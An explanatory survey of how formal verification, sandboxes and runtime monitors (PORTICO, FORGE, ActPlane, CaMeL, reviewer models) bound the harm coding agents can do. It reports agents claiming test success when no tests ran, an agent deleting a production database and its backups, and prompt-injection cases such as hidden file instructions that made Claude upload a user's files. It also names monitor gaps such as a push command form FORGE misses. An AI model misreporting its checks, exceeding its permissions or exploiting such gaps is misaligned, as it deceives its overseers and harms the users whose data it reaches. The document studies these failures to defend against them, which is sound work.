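Specialists make the same kinds of mistakes as models. SP1 Hypercube runs programs and produces short mathematical proofs that it ran them correctly. It imitates a RISC-V processor, a type of chip whose instructions have an official formal specification. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced Lean proofs for 62 of these instructions.

*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that one of them, a jump instruction, then failed a standard test. The instruction should add two numbers and set the last binary digit of the sum to 0 to get an address. If the sum is 1001, for example, the program should jump to 1000. SP1 left the last digit unchanged, so it rejected 1001 as an invalid address and crashed.

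The theorem about this instruction was true, but its precondition required the sum to be divisible by four *before* the digit is cleared. Since 1001 is not divisible by four, the theorem did not apply to the inputs that exposed the bug. An attacker might have used the bug to interrupt a service, but could not have used it to prove a false result. Succinct has since fixed it.

An audit assisted by a language model then found deeper problems in the proofs. One theorem had preconditions that required one value to be both 0 and 1, so it applied to no input. For four other instructions, the specification described an instruction that reads a different amount of data. In the end, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

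Other bugs are in code the proof doesn't cover. Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression program, and proved that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked it with 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a way to crash the archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in the software that runs every Lean program. The proved code held up, as in the study of verified distributed systems. However, the theorem applies only to data that lean-zip compressed, and an attacker would send other data.

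Blame for such bugs can be contentious. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that Cryspen made and partly verified. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Cryspen replies in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that, in its experience, bugs appear in unverified components while large verified components stay free of them.

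Both can be right about the code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026), whose title refers to Cryspen, reports that in two of the disputed cases the program was correct and the specification was wrong. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the build settings skipped the proofs that would have connected the program to the specification. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, so these accounts come from one side of the dispute, but anyone can check the exact lines of code the post identifies.

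### Security properties that every program shares

Some security properties are the same for every program, so a company doesn't have to work out what it wants. The best example is *memory safety*, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes OSS-Verify, a system that needs no separately written specification. It starts from a *fuzz harness*, a small program that developers already use to feed random data to a library. It then proves that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally without memory errors or failed assertions. The proof covers only the ways the harness uses the library, and the system handles only single-threaded programs for one type of processor.

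Proofs of this kind now exist for important software. The company Runtime Verification proved that nothing an app sends can make one component of Android's Binder driver panic, which is a controlled crash. That component decodes data from apps on three billion devices. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents wrote proofs for parts of a common decompression library, while people controlled the specifications. Those proofs depend on preconditions that any unverified code calling the library must meet.

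The company's web application gains little from this, because it runs in JavaScript, which already prevents most memory errors. *Injection* is a greater danger. If the reset page inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, an attacker can enter text that the database treats as part of the command. The general rule is that untrusted text must never change the structure of a command. This rule resembles Tether's rules about labeled data but applies inside the application. Database libraries that send commands and data separately enforce the rule by design, so a checker mainly has to confirm that no code bypasses them. Someone still has to list every source of untrusted text and every program that might interpret that text as a command.

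For cryptography and network protocols, the specification is a public standard. Translating it into formal logic can introduce errors, as with Philipp's encryption keys, but published test cases and independently written programs help people find these errors. Timing is harder, and Philipp tested whether the encryption code takes the same time for every secret but did not prove that it does.

### Rules that belong to one application

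Nobody publishes a standard for who may see which record in the company's application. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) shows what can go wrong with rules that are specific to one application. It compared a real payment workflow with a formal model and identified seven gaps, all in the handling of failures. In two runs on a simulated payment service, the unmodified workflow charged $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked them as paid. The program did not crash, corrupt memory or run an attacker's command, so no general property would have ruled this out, and someone had to decide that an order may be marked as paid only if its full price has been received.

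| Property | Who supplies the specification | How far people can specify it today |
|---|---|---|
| No memory errors | The programming language | Exactly, given a model of the environment |
| No injection | A general rule and a list of inputs and interpreters | Exactly, if the list is complete |
| Correct cryptography | A public standard | Mostly, with timing the main exception |
| Who may see or change which record | The company | One rule at a time, after someone has made each decision |

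Individual rules in the last row can be simple to write. "A customer may read only their own orders" is one line, and an agent could probably prove that a small application obeys it. But the company then has to decide what to allow for support staff, shared accounts and the accountant who needs last year's invoices, and each exception changes the rule.

A verified component can enforce whatever policy the company chooses. The Dafny proof of Amazon's authorization engine gives good reason to believe that the engine applies its customers' policies correctly, but the proof would still hold if one of those policies let every shopper read everyone's orders.

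## Keeping a specification true while the codebase changes

Even a correct policy and a finished proof describe only one version of a codebase, and the next version may need different ones. In a 1980 paper, Meir Lehman distinguished programs defined by a specification from programs that change the world they operate in. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) summarizes the paper, and *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) gives later definitions.

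In Lehman's classification, an *S-type* program is acceptable if and only if it satisfies a formal specification. An *E-type* program carries out a human activity or deals with a real-world problem, and people judge it by its results. Once people use an E-type program, it "has become a part of the world it models". *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013) argues that nobody can fully specify such a program, because nobody can anticipate everything about its surroundings and because the program starts to change those surroundings as soon as people use it.

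A web shop is E-type. Before the company adds password reset, customers who forget their passwords have to phone support. Afterward they get used to emails with reset links, so criminals start sending imitations. The company may then want to limit how many reset emails a stranger can trigger, which it had no reason to specify before. Launching the feature can therefore make the specification incomplete, even if it was right on launch day.

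A compiler is much closer to S-type. Lehman and Ramil put compilers in that class because they are generally formally specified, although many language standards are written in prose. But a compiler has to be revised when its language changes, and developers also want fast compilation and clear error messages, which the language's definition doesn't cover. A compiler's repository therefore has an S-type core with E-type parts around it.

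Lehman and Ramil say that most systems businesses rely on are E-type, so most repositories that coding agents work on probably are too. Critics have questioned the data behind Lehman's broader laws of software evolution, and Godfrey and German report that later studies cast doubt on several of them. But those doubts mainly concern how regularly software grows, not whether software in use has to keep changing.

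Lehman thought developers could divide any system until every module was small enough to be S-type. The `reset` function and its contract are such a module. But Lehman and Ramil warn that these modules acquire E-type characteristics once they are in use. For example, if thieves began breaking into customers' email accounts, the company might cut the one-hour limit in clause 8 to ten minutes. The old proof would still be valid, but only for the one-hour limit.

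### Four ways a correct policy goes out of date

The policy for the agent can go out of date too, even if nobody changes their mind about security.

| What changes | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files and dependencies move | A developer moves the settings file that holds the mail key, but the rule that labels it Secret still names the old path | The monitor no longer treats the key as secret |
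| The task grows | The company decides to send reset codes by text message as well | The agent can't reach the text-message provider, because no clause permits it |
| A permission outlasts its purpose | The agent gets access to the folder for database changes so that it can add the token table | It can still write there while it corrects the wording of an email |
| The agent edits files that configure its own limits | The agent rewrites the project's test script | Permission to run `npm test` now covers whatever the new script does |

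When a path in a permission is outdated, the agent can't do its work and someone notices, but an outdated path in a prohibition or a label removes the protection without causing any visible error. A program could check after every change that each path in the policy still exists. This would catch the moved settings file, but not a second key that a developer pastes into a file that used to be harmless.

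A dependency can change while its name stays the same. For example, the next version of an approved email library may depend on new packages. The company could approve exact versions instead of names, but then it would have to approve each security fix too.

Clause 12 forbids the agent from changing the clauses, the labels or the monitor, but other files also affect what the agent can do. In a JavaScript project, `package.json` contains both the list of packages and the test script. The agent has to edit this file to add an email library, so a rule about the whole file can't allow that edit and also forbid a change to the test script. A check would have to compare the scripts before and after the edit. Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit, raise a similar problem.

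### What agents do with stale instructions

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are not formal policies, but they go out of date for the same reasons. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Treude and Baltes in which a checker found outdated references to code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a separate study of 441 company repositories, in which developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them.

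Xu and Wu also tested what agents do when the instruction file and the code conflict. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file required one convention and the code consistently used another, such as `print` instead of a logging library. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed the existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and 17 of those runs broke tests that the project had passed before.

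Xu and Wu attribute this to the way the text reaches the model. The harness presents the file as instructions but the code as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output less authority as a defense against prompt injection. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code priority over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

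That sentence would be risky for security rules. If the file forbids building database commands from visitors' text and an old module does it anyway, the code is wrong and the agent should follow the file. Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent, such as running the tests before each commit, from descriptions of the code. But both are often written as commands, and in their experiment the file was always the outdated source.

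A stale instruction can also undermine a check. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three real outdated instructions in 732 runs with two models. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed, and agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. They often passed the output through a program that shortened it and reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

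The agents nearly always recovered and fixed the bug, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run. None of them repaired the instruction file. Another of the three instructions gave the location of some code, but it never misled the agents because their tasks didn't require it. Three cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but the failed check matters for formal policies. A rule such as "run the tests before pushing" is useless if the monitor only checks for the command and a report of success. The rule should also require that some minimum number of tests ran.

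### PORTICO: permissions that end with a subtask

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, addresses permissions that outlast their purpose. The paper, from June 2026, describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it is over. Its policy is a *task contract*, which for the password reset might contain:

```
at the start:   read and write the login code and its tests
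on request:     write to the folder for database changes,
                until the database test passes or the phase ends
never:          read the mail key, connect to any host
```

A temporary permission then goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks to write to the folder for database changes. PORTICO refuses unless the contract lists this request and its conditions hold.
2. PORTICO creates a *handle*, a reference that works only for that folder and that kind of access.
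3. The agent uses the handle to make its changes, and PORTICO checks the handle each time.
4. A trusted event ends the permission, such as a test that PORTICO itself started and that passed. The model's own statement that it has finished doesn't count.
5. PORTICO removes the handle from the options it gives the model and rejects any later attempt to use it.

The agent could prolong its access by leaving the test failing, so the contract must also end that access when the phase ends. Regaining it requires a new grant based on a new trusted event, such as a person's approval.

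Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both systems let the agent finish its task. After the subtask ended, the comparison system let the agent reuse the old permission in all ten runs, while PORTICO did so in none. In six further cases, the model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired permission to write a file, change Git's settings or hooks, or send data over the network. The comparison system carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

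These were small, controlled tests, and a system that never withdraws permissions could hardly have produced a different result. They show that PORTICO's mechanism works, but not how often agents misuse leftover permissions in ordinary work. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as checks of reproducibility, not as independent samples. Most of these runs used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model.

Agents also completed fewer tasks with PORTICO in the tests. On one set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 of 185 with a fixed list of permissions. When PORTICO could not grant anything beyond the initial permissions, the success rate fell to 21%. In a separate test on real repositories, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and in all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts had withdrawn a permission too early.

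Someone also has to write the contract. A model could draft one for each task, as Conseca does with its policies, but Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or review. PORTICO handles a growing task only if whoever wrote the contract foresaw the growth. If the contract doesn't mention the text-message provider, the agent has to stop until a person changes the contract. This is inconvenient but much safer than giving the agent broad access in advance.

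### Proofs that follow the code

Contracts avoid much of the work of redoing proofs after each edit, because a proof about a caller depends only on the contract of the function it calls. Suppose the agent rewrites `issue` to use random tokens instead of a counter. If the new code meets the old contract, every proof about the pages that call `issue` is still valid. If the contract changes, the verifier has to recheck those pages, but it can ignore the rest of the application unless the pages' contracts change too.

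*VERDICT* (2026) applies this to C programs by assigning an agent to each function. Each agent proves a contract for its function and publishes it to the agents responsible for its callers. When the contract of a called function changes, the agent rechecks only the affected proofs. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) compares incremental verification to regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests to see whether a change broke anything. The tool focuses on the part of the program that the change affects, and the existing guarantee still holds for the rest.

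The old version of the code can also serve as the specification. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) describes a method in which someone chooses a property to preserve, and a verifier checks that the new version behaves like the old one wherever the old one had that property. This comparison is undecidable in general, so the method uses contracts in place of the functions that the program calls. A vague contract can make the verifier reject a harmless change, but not accept a harmful one.

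Some changes break a proof even though the program is still correct. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tested proofs after refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does. A mechanical edit that inserted one name into the proof repaired 109 of 139 failures, with a median change of two tokens. The researchers tried the edit only on failures that suited it, so most proof repairs may not be this easy.

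Harder repairs need an agent. *ProofCoder* (2026) raised the share of successful proofs to 60%, from 47% for the best earlier system, and cut the cost of running the model by about half. In *VerusWeave* (2026), which removes parts of the proofs from concurrent Verus programs, agents restored 56 to 64 of 75 small proofs but only 5 to 8 of 17 whole modules. Spending more on an attempt did not lead to more successes. The test leaves the programs unchanged, so it doesn't measure how well agents adapt a proof to new code. A system in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) updates a compiler's correctness proofs when it fixes a bug in the compiler.

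An agent that can't repair a proof may weaken the contract instead. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that people review only changes to the contracts between modules and to shared data types, and leave the rest to the verifier. Before a person sees a change, automatic checks would reject unproved assumptions. They would also plant bugs in the code to confirm that the proof then fails. People would have much less to read, but they would still have to recognize a bad contract, and the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study accepted about half of the wrong assertions they saw.

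### Checking what regenerated code does

If agents can write a component in minutes, a company may replace it often, and each version would need a new proof. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, suggest leaving the code unproved and comparing its actions with a fixed specification. Their September 2026 position paper uses the example of a disk driver, the program through which an operating system controls a disk. The generated driver can only propose commands. A handwritten *mediator* is the only component that can send them to the disk:

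1. The operating system asks to write some data to blocks 100 to 107 of the disk. The mediator keeps a copy of this request.
2. The driver proposes a command for the disk.
3. The mediator checks that the address, the length and the source of the data match the request. The driver may choose only the command's place in the queue, from the places that are free.
4. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command and records the result. Otherwise, nothing reaches the disk.

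Suppose the request is to write to block 100, but the driver proposes block 200, which would overwrite other data. Block 200 is a valid address and the data comes from the right place in memory, so a monitor that checked only permissions would allow the command. The mediator rejects the command because it doesn't match the request. The company can regenerate the driver as often as it likes without proving anything again, because the meaning of a write request stays the same.

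Hu and colleagues list six conditions for this to work. It must be possible to tell from each action which operation it belongs to. The mediator must have all the information the specification refers to, be able to group actions by operation and put them in order, and control every route to the outside world. All the possible results of an action must be known, and the mediator must receive an explicit request whenever data must survive a crash. In a file system, writes to individual disk blocks fail the first condition because the same write might be part of creating a folder, deleting one or corrupting the disk.

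A mediator for the password reset could control the table of passwords. The reset page would submit a new password for Ana's account, and the mediator would accept it only with a live token for that account, then mark the token as used. This would enforce most of clause 8 however often the agent rewrote the page. Hu and colleagues have not built or measured such a system, so the idea is untested. Someone would have to update the mediator if the company changed the time limit.

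### Rewrites and new features

The fixed reference can also be an entire program. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate 535,496 lines of Bun from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the model use would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

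The agents had two descriptions of what the new program should do, the old code and Bun's test suite. They translated the old code file by file while other copies of Claude looked for differences. The test suite is in TypeScript, so it worked on both versions. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on every platform, with none deleted or skipped, and after he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

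Even this specification had gaps, and the port introduced 19 known regressions. In one, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, and that call always ran. The agents replaced it with Rust's similar-looking `debug_assert!`, which the compiler leaves out of release builds by default, along with any function call inside it. As a result, part of Bun's development server stopped working in release builds only.

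Some of the old behavior was also not worth keeping. One test required an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables. The test failed because the Rust version used less memory and could read the file. The agents copied at least one old bug into the new code.

The port took only 11 days, which probably helped as well because the old program had little time to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually run late because the team keeps adding features to the old program, so a nine-month project can take more than two years.

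A new feature has no such reference. No earlier version of the company's application has a password reset, so neither the old code nor the old tests can show how long a link should last. The old version can still help with frame conditions, such as the requirement that existing customers can sign in as before. But some old behavior may have to change. If a thief has signed in to Ana's account, a password reset should probably sign the thief out, although changing a password never signed anyone out before. The company has to decide this, and a check against the old version would report the sign-out as a regression even if it is correct.

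## What partial specifications and runtime checks can guarantee

A company that can't write a complete specification can still rule out particular harms. An exact statement of such a guarantee has four parts:

- the harms it names
- the actions it mediates, meaning those that a mechanism checks before they take effect
- the components it trusts to work correctly
- what it leaves open

Suppose a sandbox enforces clause 5 of the password-reset specification, which allows connections only to the package registry and the company's repository. The sandbox checks every connection that a process inside it tries to open and blocks those to any other host. This guarantee depends on the operating system, the traffic filter and the list of hosts being correct. It doesn't cover what the agent sends to the two permitted hosts or any property of the code it writes.

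Guarantees of this kind can be combined. Suppose one mechanism rules out the harms *H*₁ as long as the components *T*₁ work, and another rules out *H*₂ as long as *T*₂ work. Running both rules out *H*₁ ∪ *H*₂ as long as everything in *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ works, so each new mechanism covers more harms but makes the combined guarantee depend on more components. A harm in both sets is harder to cause, because both mechanisms have to fail. But if both depend on the same operating system, one bug there can defeat both.

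| Mechanism | Harms it names | Actions it mediates | Components it trusts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Use of files, hosts or credentials outside a fixed set | File and network operations inside the sandbox | The operating system or virtual machine, the network filter and the settings | Misuse of whatever the agent can reach |
| Rules on each action | Forbidden actions, or actions in a forbidden order | The actions the monitor can observe | The monitor, its record of earlier actions and the rules | Harms that look like permitted actions |
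| Plan fixed in advance | Steps that an attacker adds to a task | The agent's tool calls | The planning model and the program that carries out the plan | Mistakes in the plan, and what happens inside a tool |
| Publication gate | Release of code that fails a stated check | Merges and releases | The repository server, the build server and the scanners | Flaws that no check looks for |
| Staging and rollback | Permanent loss of stored files or data | Changes to data that has a protected copy | The copies and whatever protects them | Leaks, and effects outside the copied data |
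| Model-based reviewer | None for certain, because it estimates risk | The actions the harness sends it | The reviewing model | Dangerous actions that it misjudges |

### Isolation of files, networks and credentials

Isolation limits what the agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes a different design for each of three products:

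- The chat product claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files.
- Claude Code runs commands in a sandbox on the developer's machine. They can read files and write inside the project folder, but by default they can't use the network.
- Claude Cowork, for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. It can reach only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's credentials stay outside.

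Anthropic chose the strictest boundary on a user's machine for Cowork because office workers usually can't judge a shell command. Developers often can, so Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to ask them for approval.

OpenAI's Codex has similar defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access and can write only in the workspace. The workspace's `.git` and `.codex` folders are read-only, which protects Git hooks and Codex's own settings from the agent. An ordinary commit writes to `.git`, so it has to run outside the sandbox.

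The cloud version of Codex first runs a setup phase with network access and any secrets it needs to install packages. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. For the password reset, someone would have to add the email library to the setup list in advance or give the agent some network access.

Keeping credentials away from the agent gives an unusually strong guarantee. As Anthropic points out, a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, the model or an attacker. The dummy mail key works this way. An agent with no credentials for the production database, and no way to get them, couldn't repeat the PocketOS deletion either.

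An agent often needs some access to outside services, though. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker proposes sending every tool call through a gateway that checks it against exact rules. Network controls stop the agent from sending anything by another route. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, and never more than the customer paid, a company using it knows the most it can lose on refunds without knowing anything about the model. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which sells such a gateway.

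Even isolation that works perfectly can permit harm. Cowork must be able to reach Anthropic's own service. In a case that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, instructions hidden in a file led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter let the data through because the destination was on its list. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session, and it recommends treating every function of a permitted host as available to the agent. By that standard, clause 5 should specify both the hosts the agent may contact and the requests it may make, such as downloads from the registry.

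Other failures have happened because an action escaped the check or because someone could tamper with a trusted component. These are failures of implementation and do not disprove the guarantee, which applies only if every action is checked and the trusted components work, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states. Engineers can usually repair a faulty filter more easily than they can discover a missing requirement. But a company needs evidence that its own implementation meets these conditions. Anthropic reports that standard components, such as virtual machines and system-call filters, held up, while the flaws appeared in the software it had built around them. This supports choosing widely used components and adding a second mechanism against the worst harms.

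### FORGE: rules about what an action depends on

A sandbox can block every push or allow every push to one server, but it cannot express the rule "push only after a security scan". FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, handles such rules with an *event graph*. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge leads from one event to a later event that may depend on it. For example, a model's response depends on everything in its history, and a tool's result depends on the call that requested it.

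Before an action takes effect, FORGE combines the graph with the company's Datalog rules and works out every fact that follows. If one of those facts is that it must deny the action, it blocks the action and tells the agent why. Here is a simplified form of its rule for pushes:

```
passed(s)      if  s is a result from the code scanner, s reports a pass,
                   and the attempted push depends on s
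covered(e)     if  e is a recent edit, and some passed(s) depends on e
uncovered(e)   if  e is a recent edit, and covered(e) does not follow
deny(push)     if  uncovered(e) follows for any e
```

Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated the rule on Copilot Chat, a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. The agent had added a search page with an injection flaw. The same sequence for the password reset would be:

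| Step | Event | Edits without a passing scan | Push allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit E1 puts a visitor's text directly into a database command | E1 | |
| 2 | The agent tries to push | E1 | No |
| 3 | The scanner reports the injection flaw | E1 | |
| 4 | Edit E2 sends the command and the text separately | E1, E2 | |
| 5 | The scanner reports a pass, and its result depends on E1 and E2 | None | |
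| 6 | The agent tries to push | None | Yes |

An agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning before editing, because a scan result doesn't depend on later edits. The full policy has similar rules for secrets and, when an edit changes the package list, for known flaws in dependencies. Another rule blocks further edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes lack a passing scan, so the agent finds problems while they are still easy to trace.

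This rule only targets *unscanned* pushes, so FORGE will let a vulnerable push through if the scanner misses the flaw. The published rule checks that a passing scan followed each edit, but not which files the scanner read. It also recognizes a push by looking for `git push` in the command, so it misses `git -C . push`. A company could improve both tests without changing the graph.

FORGE's main security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. The researchers ran each setup five times, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks per run. The table shows the runs in which the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defense included in the benchmark.

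| Added defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with rules about each action's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow rules come from FIDES, the labeling system by Costa and colleagues, and forbid any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's history. The other rules depend on whether the user requested that kind of action and where its target came from, so an agent can read an untrusted document and still pay a bill that the user asked it to pay. With these more specific rules, agents completed nearly twice as many tasks with almost the same security.

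In most of the remaining successful attacks, no forbidden action took effect. When the researchers counted an attack as a failure if FORGE had blocked all its actions, the last two rates fell to 0.3% and 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded concerned the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test. None of the tasks involved coding, the agent ran on the older model GPT-4o, and the attacks were a standard set not adapted to FORGE.

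### ActPlane: rules inside the operating system

FORGE observes tool calls and network requests made through certain libraries. A program that the agent starts can act in other ways, and Palumbo and colleagues guarantee nothing about those actions. ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, moves the checks into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel handles the file, process and network operations of every program the agent starts, including a script run by another script.

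ActPlane's rules can also depend on the order of events. One rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the agent last changed a source file. ActPlane can block an operation before it happens, end the process responsible, or only send the agent a reminder.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that ask the agent to do something harmful, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's settings. A language model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. The agent did the unsafe thing in 106 tasks without ActPlane, and the kernel stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those (74%) when ActPlane was used. This rate excludes 58 tasks for which the model wrote no rules because the description named no concrete operation to forbid.

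The 28 misses were of three kinds:

- The harm was in what the agent said in a message.
- The harm was in the text it wrote to a file.
- The harm happened inside another service, such as a change to a database in a separate container.

Zheng and colleagues consider the first two outside ActPlane's purpose. In the third, the rules covered the right harm, but the agent caused it by a route that ActPlane didn't check. A coding agent that sends a delete command to a remote database causes the same problem, because the kernel on the agent's machine handles the network connection but has no record of the deleted table. A sandbox without production credentials protects against this better than more kernel rules would.

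The 74% isn't a bound on unsafe behavior in general, and the tasks weren't coding tasks. But for each rule, ActPlane can guarantee that no operation it checks breaks that rule. Tether, which tries commands on a disposable copy of the files, and PORTICO, which withdraws expired permissions, give similar guarantees for other rules.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

Both monitors let the agent choose its next step after reading text from strangers. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the plan from the data instead:

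1. One model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it has no tools.
3. Ordinary code carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call.

Suppose the company asks an agent to email the release notes to the customer named in an issue. Text hidden in the issue might change which address the second model extracts, but it can't add a step that reads the mail key. A separate rule about where addresses may come from can stop the agent from emailing a stranger.

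Later systems relax the fixed plan. FIDES lets the planning model choose steps as it goes but hides some tool results from the model until they are needed. Google's Conseca and Sapien fix the policy in advance but not the steps. FORGE checks only the agent's actions and does not change its design.

A fully fixed plan is a poor fit for most coding work. Like a model that writes a policy for a single task, the planner needs details from the repository, which also contains text from strangers. It also can't plan how to fix a test that hasn't failed yet. Zheng and colleagues add that CaMeL and FIDES work at the level of tool calls, so they can't monitor what a program does once it starts. CaMeL's design is more useful for narrow jobs around the code, such as answering issues or publishing a release.

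### Gates before code is published

A gate on the company's own servers can check the agent's code however the agent produced it. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* recommends running four kinds of scan in the build process, in this order:

1. Search the code for passwords and keys.
2. Search it for common flaws, such as injection.
3. Compare its packages with lists of known vulnerabilities.
4. Check the configuration files that set up servers and permissions.

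The build stops if any scan reports a critical finding. AWS also recommends that the repository block direct pushes to protected branches, that people approve most changes before they are merged, and that someone approve the release to production. AWS sells several of the tools it names, but other companies offer equivalents.

The rule "never push to the main branch" is better checked on the server than on the agent's machine. The server receives the push whether the agent typed `git push` or started a program that pushes. The guarantee also requires that the agent's account can't change the branch's settings and that the agent can't use any other account.

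The location of a gate determines which harms it can stop. A server that scans a branch after receiving it can keep a leaked key out of production, but the key has already left the agent's machine. If the repository is public, strangers may have copied the key. Preventing the leak requires a check before the push, like FORGE's, or keeping real keys off the agent's machine.

AWS distinguishes scans that apply fixed rules from reviews that require judgment, and warns that agents can write code that passes every fixed rule and is still wrong. It recommends having a separate session review the code, preferably with a different model, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. A reviewer who knows the feature might notice that reset links never expire, so review lowers the risk of this flaw, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on that risk.

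### Staging and rollback

Some actions are harmful only because nobody can reverse them. If a company can restore a deleted folder in a minute, it may not need to forbid the deletion. Staging keeps changes in a separate copy until they pass a check, as Tether does with files. Rollback lets changes take effect and restores an earlier version if something goes wrong.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code's changes inside the project folder skip the model-based reviewer because developers can inspect them through version control. But version control protects only work that someone has saved in it. A later version of Claude Code gives the reviewer the project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent change files in a folder but not delete them.

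A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it too. PocketOS had backups, but the agent deleted them along with the database. To guarantee recovery, the company must ensure that the agent's credentials don't let it alter or delete the backups, and must have tested that it can restore them. Even then, the company loses whatever customers entered after the last backup.

Rollback can't reverse a leak. The company can replace a stolen mail key, but it can't make a leaked customer list secret again. Withdrawing a faulty reset page also doesn't return the accounts that thieves took over while it was live. Rollback therefore suits files, test databases and unpublished branches, while secrets and customers' accounts need protection in advance.

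### Reviewers that estimate risk

No fixed list of rules can anticipate every command a developer might want, so coding products need a way to decide whether to allow commands the rules don't cover. They used to ask the user. Anthropic found that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests and paid less attention as the requests increased. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that decides in the user's place.

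Claude Code's version is auto mode, which Sistla and colleagues compared with Tether. Actions that only read, and edits inside the project, go ahead without review. For nearly all other actions, such as shell commands, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for an action. It also doesn't receive tool results, where an attacker's text would usually appear. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and those actions then go through a slower check.

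In Anthropic's first tests, the second check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The whole process missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

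These rates show why a reviewer can't provide a bound. If it missed each dangerous action with probability 0.17, independently of the others, the chance that it missed at least one of five would be 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. A correct rule with complete mediation would block all five.

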